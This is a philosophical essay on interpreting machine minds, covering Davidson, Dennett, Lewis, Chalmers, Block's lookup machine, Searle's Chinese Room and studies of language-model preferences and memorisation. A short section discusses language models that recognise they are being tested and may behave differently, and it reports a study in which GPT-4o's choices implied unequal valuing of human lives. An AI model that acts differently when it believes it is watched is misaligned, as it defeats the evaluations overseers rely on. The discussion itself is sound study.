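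Davidson thinks a creature can behave cleverly without having beliefs. A fly dodges a swatter using small organs that act as gyroscopes, and an engineer who built a mechanical fly might describe it as calculating aerodynamic forces. Davidson says that neither fly gives any thought to the matter. We can also train an octopus to react differently to the letters V and W, and we may call it an error if it then picks the wrong letter. But the classification is ours, and nothing the octopus does shows that it recognises a mistake. For Davidson, a creature has concepts only if it can grasp that it may be wrong, and it could get this idea only by comparing its reactions with those of others. He therefore concludes that no animal without speech has beliefs.

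### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) is much more generous in *True Believers*. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, which is how most of us predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We ask what it ought to believe and want, given its position, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. This is the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move.

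Dennett holds that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He therefore accepts evidence similar to Davidson's but requires less of it, since the object need not have a language or understand that error is possible.

Attributing beliefs in this way looks too easy. Dennett observes that one could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will not move is always correct. But we already knew that and chose the lectern's attitudes to fit, so treating it as an agent adds no predictive power.

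Dennett also considers an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians understood physics so well that they could predict people from the motions of particles, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. If believers are things that we need the intentional stance to predict, we would seem to be believers for one another but not for the Martians.

Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern in events. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but not see that there are countless other ways to place that order, with different movements or even a different broker, and that nearly all of them would affect the market in the same way. In another example, a woman answers the telephone and asks her husband to bring wine when he comes home with his boss. Anyone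 who overhears her can predict that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian would have to trace particles through every junction on the route, including a narrowly avoided collision.

So someone with complete physical knowledge does not automatically know what people believe, which is close to Davidson's conclusion about programs. But the Martians have enough evidence. They can predict everything we do, so they could find the pattern if they looked for it. Dennett concedes that they must also have the necessary concepts, because anyone who makes predictions and takes part in a contest already thinks of himself as having beliefs and goals.

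Dennett's criterion concerns behaviour, but he thinks it has consequences for a system's internal machinery. If we say a thermostat has beliefs, we have little reason to say they are about heat, since the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it eyes that recognise shivering people, facts about the winter in Winnipeg, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would need much more complicated machinery. That machinery would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, until we could not imagine it working anywhere else.

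This weakens one of Davidson's examples. The flight computer has so few rules that they suit a wine merchant just as well. A program that booked flights, rerouted passengers in bad weather and answered their complaints would be very hard to reuse for a wine merchant. Form never strictly determines meaning, as Dennett agrees, but people may be able to think of only one interpretation of a complicated enough system.

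### Lewis and the inside of Karl

The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allowed the interpreter to know everything physical. He imagines a man called Karl. We know all the physical facts about him, including his smallest parts, his history, and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. From these we have to find out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis is not proposing an investigation that anyone could carry out. He is asking how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, and he answers with six principles that he takes from common sense:

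- Karl should believe and want roughly what we would have believed and wanted with his experience and training, including our mistakes.
- His beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for the way he moves.
- He should generally intend to say things only when they are true, and expect the same of the people he talks to.
- A finite set of rules, preferably simple ones, should give the meanings of all his sentences.
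- What he believes should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy.
- His beliefs should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis doubts that Davidson's method is adequate, because it relies too heavily on which sentences a speaker accepts and neglects the role of beliefs outside language. He was discussing Davidson's work up to 1971, before the theory based on preferences. Lewis would first work out the speaker's beliefs and desires, using all of the speaker's behaviour and the evidence he has met in his life, and then work out what his words mean.

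Lewis allows facts about Karl's inner workings as evidence, but his principles mention only what Karl does, what he would do and what he has experienced. Lewis also keeps specialised science out of the principles, because everybody shares the concept of belief and a definition that relied on brain research would define a different concept. On the 1974 account, Karl's inner workings matter because of the behaviour they would produce. Knowing them would still be very useful, since they determine what he would do in situations he has never met.

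Inner states become more important in Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he says he was wrong to consider Karl in isolation. He compares people with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a particular hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this kind. Suppose the state does something different in one defective calculator. Nothing in that calculator's own behaviour would suggest that the number is in register 17. Lewis says the number is still there, because the best interpretation of the whole kind assigns it to that state.

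If Lewis is right, looking inside an individual can correct a mistake made by watching that individual alone. A person could have a belief that fails to affect his actions in the usual way, if he is in the state that is normally that belief in human beings. The same reasoning would apply to a damaged copy of a machine whose other copies we had already interpreted. Lewis admits that it is sometimes unclear which kind an individual belongs to. Somebody also has to interpret the kind first, and that depends on the six principles and on behaviour.

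Lewis is also less willing than Davidson to accept rival interpretations. He accepts that there may be no single correct interpretation when none fits perfectly. But if two interpretations perfectly satisfied all the principles we had and still disagreed about someone's beliefs, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. The job applicant's preferences fit two different opinions about her chances, so Lewis would presumably look for something else to distinguish those opinions.

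### A log of a machine's thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's problem to computers. The task is to find a system's propositional attitudes, given the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, internal activity, inputs, outputs and history. Lewis could only imagine having such complete information about Karl, but engineers have nearly all of it for an artificial network.

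Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would record a machine's attitudes as they change. For a machine playing chess, the log might list the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to a certain square, and the resulting goal of moving the queen there. No log could be complete, because someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log would have to be limited to the thoughts that are active at the time, or to the most important ones.

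Researchers have had more success finding individual concepts inside networks than finding whole thoughts. Chalmers explains why concepts are not enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a machine, it may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when we know the proposition, we also need to know the system's attitude toward it. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

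To get from computational facts to attitudes such as beliefs and desires, we need a theory of what gives an inner state its content. Chalmers finds two principles in most existing theories. According to the first, which concerns information, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with under the right conditions. A state that is active when the input contains cats may therefore represent cats. According to the second, which concerns use, a state represents whatever the resulting processing and behaviour are directed at. If we artificially strengthen the same state and the system starts talking about cats, that is further evidence that the state represents them. For desires, the corresponding principle is roughly that a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

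Neither principle seems to be enough by itself. The information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract matters such as addition or democracy, which do not act on our senses. The use principle works better for those but often fails to determine a single content. The two principles also give different results for the flight computer. Its "0830" carries information about a departure time because a clerk copied it from the real timetable, so by the first principle the row is about a flight. But the machine would use the row in exactly the same way if it were about bottles of wine, so the second principle gives hardly any reason to say that it is about a flight.

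Chalmers contrasts his approach with Davidson's, which he classifies as behaviourist, but in some ways the two are closer than this suggests. Davidson said that a *program* does not reveal thought, and Chalmers allows far more information than a program, including history and surroundings. Chalmers also accepts that acting on one's beliefs to get what one wants is plausibly part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. They differ about what an inner state could contribute. On the information principle, we might learn what a state represents by observing when it is active, even if it has not yet affected the machine's behaviour.

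This depends on whether anyone can find the theory. Chalmers says that we have nothing close to a complete one and that it isn't obvious that one is possible. Anyone who proposed one would have to test it on creatures whose thoughts we already know, and so far we have found out what people think by interpreting them.

A working thought log might show what a machine would be thinking if it thought at all, but it would still not establish that the machine thinks. Chalmers proposes to record attitudes in a "generalized" sense, in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. Engineers can therefore work on the log without settling whether machines have minds, which he treats as a separate project.

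### Do language models have coherent preferences?

One part of an interpreter's work, finding out what the subject prefers, is fairly easy to try on a language model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, and in both orders because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

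They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the value of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with a variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better these averages and variances predict choices that the researchers didn't use to calculate them, the more coherent the preferences are.

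More capable models were more coherent on every measure. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, whereas random choices would form one a quarter of the time. The value that more capable models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest calculated value more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

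Later studies have confirmed part of this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) calculated values for seven newer models in four domains, including religion and government policy. These values correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the calculation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined which real tasks models choose, instead of asking them what they prefer, and again found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. It cites another 2026 study of revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence.

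*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied a stricter test, with less favourable results. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would fail, even though its preferences are not circular. Every model tested failed significantly often on every set of questions, and no single order of preference with the same random noise for every option could explain the failures. Having few circular preferences is therefore weak evidence that a model has a single stable set of values. The results don't refute Mazeika and colleagues, who allow some outcomes to be noisier than others, because unequal noise can produce such failures even when there is only one underlying order.

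A model's choices may also be coherent but have little influence on anything else it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the values that researchers calculate from a model's choices and its behaviour in further experiments. On Davidson's and Dennett's views, this gap is a serious defect, because it is doubtful that someone has a desire if it hardly affects what they do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has the kind of stable utility function that welfare economists need.

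The format of the questions can also make a model look indifferent between outcomes when it is ignoring them. If researchers swap the order of the options, a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore tests whether a model treats an option the same way under different labels. It also points out that nothing in the architecture of language models guarantees that their choices will obey the axioms of rational choice. Someone who knew only the architecture would have to test a particular model's choices to find out how coherent they were.

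Davidson's complaint about psychologists applies even more strongly here. Mazeika and colleagues assume that "You receive a pet parrot" means to the model what it means to us, but it is unclear what receiving a parrot would be for a language model. Its choice might reflect what people write about parrots. They also had Llama 3.3 answer as various American politicians would, and calculated a different set of values for each politician. So one network can produce many sets of preferences depending on its instructions. A coherent set may belong to a character the model is playing, just as a novelist can give a villain consistent desires without sharing them.

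### Models that recognise a test

Interpreters of all these kinds assume that the behaviour they observe is a fair sample. But language models sometimes remark during a test that they may be in one. A model can notice this without behaving differently. If it does behave differently, its test answers are poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

People also behave better when they know someone is watching, and Lewis allowed for this by making an exception for anyone with a reason for deception or secrecy. To apply the exception to Karl, we must already know quite a lot about what he believes and wants. An interpreter who has only a language model's test answers may have no way to learn this about the model. Evidence from inside the model could help even if it could not show what the model believes. For example, if engineers found an internal state that responded to signs of a test, and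 suppressing it changed the model's answers, they would have a reason to distrust the original answers.

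## Block's argument that inner workings decide intelligence

The American philosopher Ned Block thinks that evidence about a machine's inner workings could show that it has no intelligence at all, even if all its answers are good.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every situation, including ones that never arise, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people.

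### Improving Turing's criterion

Block tries to state the strongest version of the idea that intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence before he attacks it. Passing Turing's test is a poor definition of intelligence, because a machine might pass by luck or because the judge is gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the chatbot he had written.

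Block therefore drops the judge and asks only whether the replies are sensible. He doubts that anyone could define "sensible" without assuming what intelligence is, but he lets the behaviourist use the word. He also requires sensible replies to anything the questioner might have said, not just to the questions actually asked. Finally, he requires a capacity rather than actual behaviour, because a paralysed person can't reply and an intelligent machine might have reasons to hide its intelligence. The improved criterion defines intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks.

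This version avoids an objection that had badly damaged behaviourism about pain. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and we can also imagine people who only pretend to be in pain. But it seems that pretending perfectly to be intelligent would itself take intelligence. Block set out to describe something that could keep up this pretence without being intelligent.

### A reply for every conversation

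Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Now imagine programmers with unlimited time and help. They write down every opening remark a judge could type, with one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they write everything the judge could type next, with one sensible reply to each, and they continue until every conversation is an hour long. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine what Block's aunt would say. In a later essay, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, she answers "Ask my nephew, he's the professor" when told "Explain general relativity."

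The machine finds the judge's remark in this branching tree of conversations, prints the reply stored under it, and waits for the next remark. It does nothing else. Whatever the judge types, the reply is sensible, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers often call it Blockhead. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If the improved criterion is right, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any remarks is intelligent.
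2. A lookup machine could have this capacity.
3. The lookup machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity for intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence.
5. An intelligent person could behave in exactly the same way as the machine.
6. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block admits that he has not quite shown that the machine could give the same replies as a real person. He suggests that the programmers could use a psychological theory of his aunt to work out exactly what she would say.

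The premise that the machine is not intelligent needs more support, and Block offers a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. But he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Once we know this, we no longer take his moves as evidence of talent. Block concludes that we already consider how someone produces a performance when we judge intelligence, so he is not giving the word "intelligence" a new meaning.

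### Could such a machine exist?

To get an idea of how big the tree would be, take an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The number of strings of 1,000 characters is:

27^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10^1431

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one string, they could hold every string of 55 characters, the length of "Could you tell me what time the flight to London leaves". Most longer strings are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave far too many to store. Even if only one in 10^1000 made sense, 10^431 would remain.

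Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation is 10^1500 strings. The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to remarks of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and still finds about 10^367 possibilities at each turn. The underlying difficulty, according to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), is that the resources the table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This helps defenders of Turing's test, and the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no memorising machine could pass it.

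Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. If "bachelor" means "unmarried man", there can't be a married bachelor even in a universe with different laws of physics. Similarly, if intelligence is defined as the capacity for sensible replies, no universe could contain an unintelligent machine with that capacity.

This is a good reply to someone who offers a definition of intelligence, but it does little to weaken Turing's test as evidence of it. We trust fingerprints even though two people could logically have the same ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, if nothing like Blockhead could exist in our universe, a machine's passing the test might still justify concluding that it is intelligent. It adds that physics may allow other ways of merely simulating intelligence.

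An objector might also demand a conversation with no time limit, since any lookup machine eventually runs out of replies, but people also run out of replies because they die. We could imagine people with unlimited memory and patience, but then we would be talking about their mental mechanisms, which Block says a behaviourist may not do.

In 1978, responding to an early version of Block's paper, Daniel Dennett proposed adding to the criterion the condition that an intelligent system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion in the searching it has to do. Block welcomes this as conceding his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition may exclude us, since human brains might only postpone the explosion long enough to get through ordinary life.

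Some recent definitions of intelligence include a condition like Dennett's. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures what a system can do relative to its size. A lookup table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (m × b), which falls towards zero as the table grows. Blockhead's table is so large that it scores almost zero, no matter how well it converses.

### Three devices that add

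A table for adding two-digit numbers is small enough to build, since the numbers from 00 to 99 form 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. One device could store all 10,000 answers. A second could use the carrying method children learn at school, and a third could use rules of thumb. The third device rounds one number to the nearest ten, which narrows the answer to ten possibilities. It works out the last digit separately and picks the only possibility that ends in that digit. It also stores some doubles, such as 35 + 35 = 70, so more than one of its rules sometimes applies.

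| Device | How it adds 36 and 59 | What a fault might do |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Finds the entry for 36 and 59, which is 95 | Spoil one answer |
| Carrying | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Make every sum that needs a carried one too small by 10 |
| Rules of thumb | 36 + 60 = 96, so the answer is between 91 and 100; 6 + 9 ends in 5, so it is 95 | Give the right last digit but miss by 10 |

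The devices always give the same answers, so we cannot tell them apart by asking for two-digit sums. If we look inside the table, we see that its entry for 36 + 59 does not depend on its entry for 36 + 58. So 9,999 correct answers give us no reason to trust the last one, unless we also think that whoever filled in the table was careful. The table also has no entry for 136 + 59. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give 13 × 12.

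When we see the carrying method, we have a reason to trust all the answers at once, and we learn that the device could add longer numbers if it had room for more digits. The rules of thumb work instead because any ten consecutive numbers include each last digit exactly once. Someone who knew this would check the rounding first if the answers started to go wrong.

None of this shows that a device understands addition. Pocket calculators can carry, and so can children who have no idea why carrying works. The carrying method also uses a table, the 100 sums of single digits that people learn by heart, so looking things up is not always a sign of stupidity. Block objects to a machine that only looks things up. He says it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. He points out that we can reject a definition of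 life on which paper clips are alive without having a better one. That is fair, but it helps little with the many devices that are more complicated than a table and less complicated than a person.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence in the lookup machine's replies belongs to its programmers. He denies that this is true of every program. If people build a machine that can learn and solve problems, he says, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. The machine is like a two-way radio with a clever person at the other end, except that the programmers did their thinking before the judge asked anything.

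If, however, the tree of conversations had come into existence by accident, as Swampman did, nobody would have thought of the pun. Block says in a footnote that this machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. But the comparisons with Jones and the radio would no longer help him, since they work by showing that the credit belongs to someone else.

McDermott argues that the table might be intelligent after all. He sets three conditions for discussing it:

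- The table must be complete. Programmers may not save space by storing the judge's name and using the same branch whether it is Pradeep or Fred, because a program with enough shortcuts of this kind is no longer trivial.
- The replies must not come from people who imagine each conversation in advance. If they did, the judge would really be talking to those people after a delay.
- We must leave open that an ordinary program could model a person's thinking. Otherwise no program could be intelligent, and the table adds nothing to the argument.

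McDermott then describes another way to make the table, starting with a program that models the aunt's mind and is assumed to be intelligent. Software that optimises programs often speeds them up by working out in advance what they would do in particular cases. If it does this for every remark the judge could make, then for every possible next remark, and so on, the program eventually becomes an enormous list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that", which is the lookup table. McDermott asks when the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

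A change can be real even if it has no sharp boundary, as when a man goes bald though no single hair makes the difference. The way the table gets its replies is also a problem, because the software has to calculate in advance the replies that the model of the aunt would give in every possible conversation. If the model thinks when it runs, the thinking may happen during this calculation, and the table would only be a record of it. McDermott rejected a table that recorded the thoughts of actors, so it is hard to see why he should accept this one.

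### Intelligent whatever its insides?

A behaviourist can insist that the lookup machine is intelligent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this is not obviously wrong. The machine processes information, though very inefficiently, and perhaps that processing and its behaviour together are enough for some intelligence.

Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing does not count as intelligent, so it allows intelligent beings to work in different ways. Block can therefore reject a machine because of its insides and still agree that it would be prejudiced to reject Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, just because their minds turned out to work differently from ours. To the objection that he himself might turn out to be a lookup machine, he replies that this is like asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?"

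Another of Block's examples is less persuasive. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and makes a robot behave as you would. He thinks that when the robot seems to do philosophy, the computer is only calculating paths, but he admits he has not fully argued for this. A functionalist might say that such complex calculations reproduce your thoughts as well as your movements. So we can agree with Block that the lookup machine is unintelligent without agreeing that every unfamiliar mechanism is.

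### A body controlled from Mars

Byrne's *Interpretivism* discusses another example of the right behaviour with the wrong source, from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do, given any past history and any present stimulation, so the body always behaves just as a human would. Peacocke concludes that the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

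Byrne finds this conclusion debatable. He suggests that the distance to Mars and the Martians' evil intentions are misleading details. If we shrank the computer and put it inside the skull, our opinion of the body's mental life ought to stay the same. But the body would then look much more like Block's machine than like a puppet, since nobody would be controlling it.

If it did matter whether thinking beings controlled the body, interpreters would also have to find out whether the Martians had thoughts before they could find out whether the body did. But the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians.

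### What looking inside can take away

Block says that knowledge of the lookup machine's processing shows "conclusively" that it has no intelligence, but he doesn't describe any processing that would show conclusively that a machine is intelligent. This asymmetry makes sense because we may be able to see that a machine lacks something intelligence requires without knowing everything that intelligence requires. If we open a clock and find that it has no power source, we know it doesn't work, but finding a battery wouldn't show that it does, because everything else has to be in order too.

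Most discoveries about a machine's workings will be less conclusive than Block's. Jones's trick removes our evidence that he is good at chess, but he may still be good at it. We can conclude that the lookup machine is unintelligent because we know everything it does, and none of it looks like thinking. If engineers found a lookup table in one part of a larger machine, they could discount the replies that came from the table, but they would not have shown that the rest of the machine was unintelligent.

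Inspecting a machine's inner workings can also strengthen the case that it is intelligent. If engineers find no hidden typist and no store of ready-made replies, they have ruled out two other explanations for its good answers. The answers are then better evidence of intelligence, although the inspection would not have shown much without them.

### Could Davidson agree?

In a footnote to his later essay, Block uses the lookup machine to argue against the view that two things cannot differ mentally unless they differ in behaviour, which he attributes to Davidson. But Davidson's verdict on Swampman conflicts with this view, so by 1987 at the latest, Davidson thought that history made a difference too.

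Davidson could accept that the lookup machine doesn't think. He complained that a computer's words might have a meaning only for its programmer, and the joke about general relativity is a clear example. He also accepted that we would stop crediting Art, the artificial man, with thoughts if we found a radio receiver in him. But Block's reason is that the machine's processing is too simple, whereas Davidson would ask how its words got their meaning.

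This difference matters for a robot version of the machine, which Block thinks is possible in principle because a robot's senses could have a finite number of possible inputs. Suppose such a robot lived among people and dogs for years, said "dog" at the right times and seemed to correct its mistakes. Interpreters would understand it easily, and it would seem to have the sort of history that Davidson asks for. Davidson could object that it had never learned anything, because its makers had decided in advance what it would do after every possible series of events. But observers could not discover this by interpreting its behaviour, and would have to look inside it or ask its makers.

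So Davidson would have to give up his claim that interpreting a device's behaviour is the only way to tell whether it has beliefs. He could still say that interpretation is the only way to find out that it has them, and that looking inside the device can sometimes show that it does not. Byrne also quotes Davidson's statement that what "a fully informed interpreter" could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. Davidson could keep this if being fully informed includes knowing about the lookup table.

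### Are language models lookup machines?

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that GPT-4 can seem to philosophers like a thought experiment made real. It can reply sensibly to an enormous range of remarks, but its developers trained it on a huge amount of human writing, so perhaps it just retrieves what people have already written.

A language model doesn't have room to store a reply for every conversation. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only do well by memorising. They found that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A random string of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 27 takes about 4,755 bits. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, could store about 1.1 million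 such strings, out of about 10^1431 possible ones. Ordinary text takes less space because it is more predictable, but the saving is far too small to make room for every conversation.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) made similar measurements on a family of much smaller models. Storage again grew roughly in line with the number of parameters, though at only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure varies a good deal between experiments, but even the higher one rules out a complete table.

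A model's limited capacity also affects how it learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of text, the models memorised until they reached their capacity, then retained less about particular texts and began to generalise. Sometimes the change is sudden, which researchers call "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe networks that for a long time seem only to memorise their training examples, then abruptly begin to get new ones right. The network usually becomes simpler inside during this change, as if it had replaced a memorised addition table with a method for adding.

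But a model that generalises may still rely on shallow tricks. Block suggested a smaller version of his machine that combined a few stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Beckmann and Queloz think language models memorise some passages word for word and use crude statistics about which words follow which, but also have more general mechanisms, which researchers have found by tracing circuits inside the models. One model might therefore recall the answer to one sum, use rules of thumb for another, and work out a third by adding the digits and carrying.

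Block's argument therefore does not show that language models are unintelligent, even though they memorise a lot. It does give us a reason to ask how a model produced a particular answer. If a model solves an examination problem, and researchers discover that it was reciting a solution from its training text, the solution is no evidence that it can do the mathematics. If it then solves a new, unpublished problem, the discovery about the first solution gives us little reason to dismiss the second.

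## Arguments that a known mechanism rules understanding out

Block rejected one kind of program, a table that stores all its replies. A year earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, another American philosopher, John Searle (1980), had argued that no program is enough for understanding, because a person could follow any formal principles and still understand nothing. He says explicitly that this goes further than the point that two machines can give the same answers while working on different formal principles. If he is right, we can know that a machine's program gives it no understanding without reading the program.

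### The Chinese Room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people would say that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand it.

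To test this view, Searle imagines carrying out the program himself. He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and handing certain characters back. He doesn't know that they call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call what he hands back answers. Eventually nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. But he understands only the English stories, and the Chinese ones are still "meaningless squiggles" to him. Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks when he handles the Chinese.

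He later put the argument into numbered premises, roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents, so they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough for it.
4. So programs are neither the same thing as minds nor enough for them.

According to a summary of his *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle considers the third premise a logical truth because one formal system can be interpreted in infinitely many ways. For example, the flight computer's rules would suit a wine merchant equally well.

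The conclusion of Searle's Chinese room argument is only that a program is not enough for a mind. Searle also makes the much stronger claim that a programmed computer's understanding "is zero". This doesn't follow from the conclusion alone, because a computer could have something besides its program that lets it understand. To support the stronger claim, Searle relies on his statement that the computer has nothing more than the man in the room. Most of the replies are objections to that statement.

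### Systems, robots and rainstorms

Researchers at Berkeley objected to Searle that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

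Searle argues that the man doesn't understand Chinese, so the system can't either, because it is now just a part of him. This inference is weak because a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A defender can say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that his stomach understands, because it also processes information at some level of description.

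Neither side settles the question. Searle describes the Chinese system as it seems to the man, who would not know what the system understood even if it understood a great deal. But Searle is right that those who say the system understands have given no reason to think so apart from its good answers, and whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute.

A group at Yale proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected with the world. Searle points out that the group thereby concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes.

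Other critics suggested a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man who runs this program by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts. He sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet.

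Comparing simulated understanding to simulated rain assumes that understanding, like rain, isn't produced by simulating it. But a perfect simulation of adding two numbers does add them. In a 1991 debate published as *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), Hauser uses this point to reverse the Chinese Room argument. He argues that if he worked through his pocket calculator's procedure by hand, he would be calculating, so the calculator must be calculating too. Since calculating is a kind of thinking, he concludes that the calculator thinks. Rapaport replies that it thinks only in a weak and unexciting sense. Searle could also answer that somebody who followed the procedure without knowing that the marks were numerals might not be calculating at all.

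### What we would say if we knew

The most relevant reply combines the others. It involves a robot with a computer in its skull that simulates all the synapses of a human brain, and nobody can tell the robot's behaviour from a person's. Searle agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think that this robot had intentionality, "as long as we knew nothing more about it". He thinks we would be assuming that anything so like us must have mental states like ours, and an inner mechanism that produces them.

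Searle says we would stop crediting a robot with a mind if we could account for its behaviour in some other way, "especially if we knew it had a formal program". If we knew that a man inside the robot was matching symbols that meant nothing to him, he argues, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", and the hypothesis that it has a mind would be "unwarranted and unnecessary". In general, he says, we "would abandon the assumption of intentionality" as soon as we knew that the behaviour came from a formal program and that the causal properties of the physical material were irrelevant.

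Turing had described much the same change of mind without claiming that it was justified. Searle says that it is justified, which is the step missing from the argument about explained machines.

Searle's reason for denying that the robot has a mind supports only a weaker conclusion. If we no longer need a mind to explain the robot's behaviour, the behaviour stops being good evidence of a mind, but that doesn't show that the robot lacks one. To deny outright that it has a mind, Searle has to go back to his original Chinese room argument.

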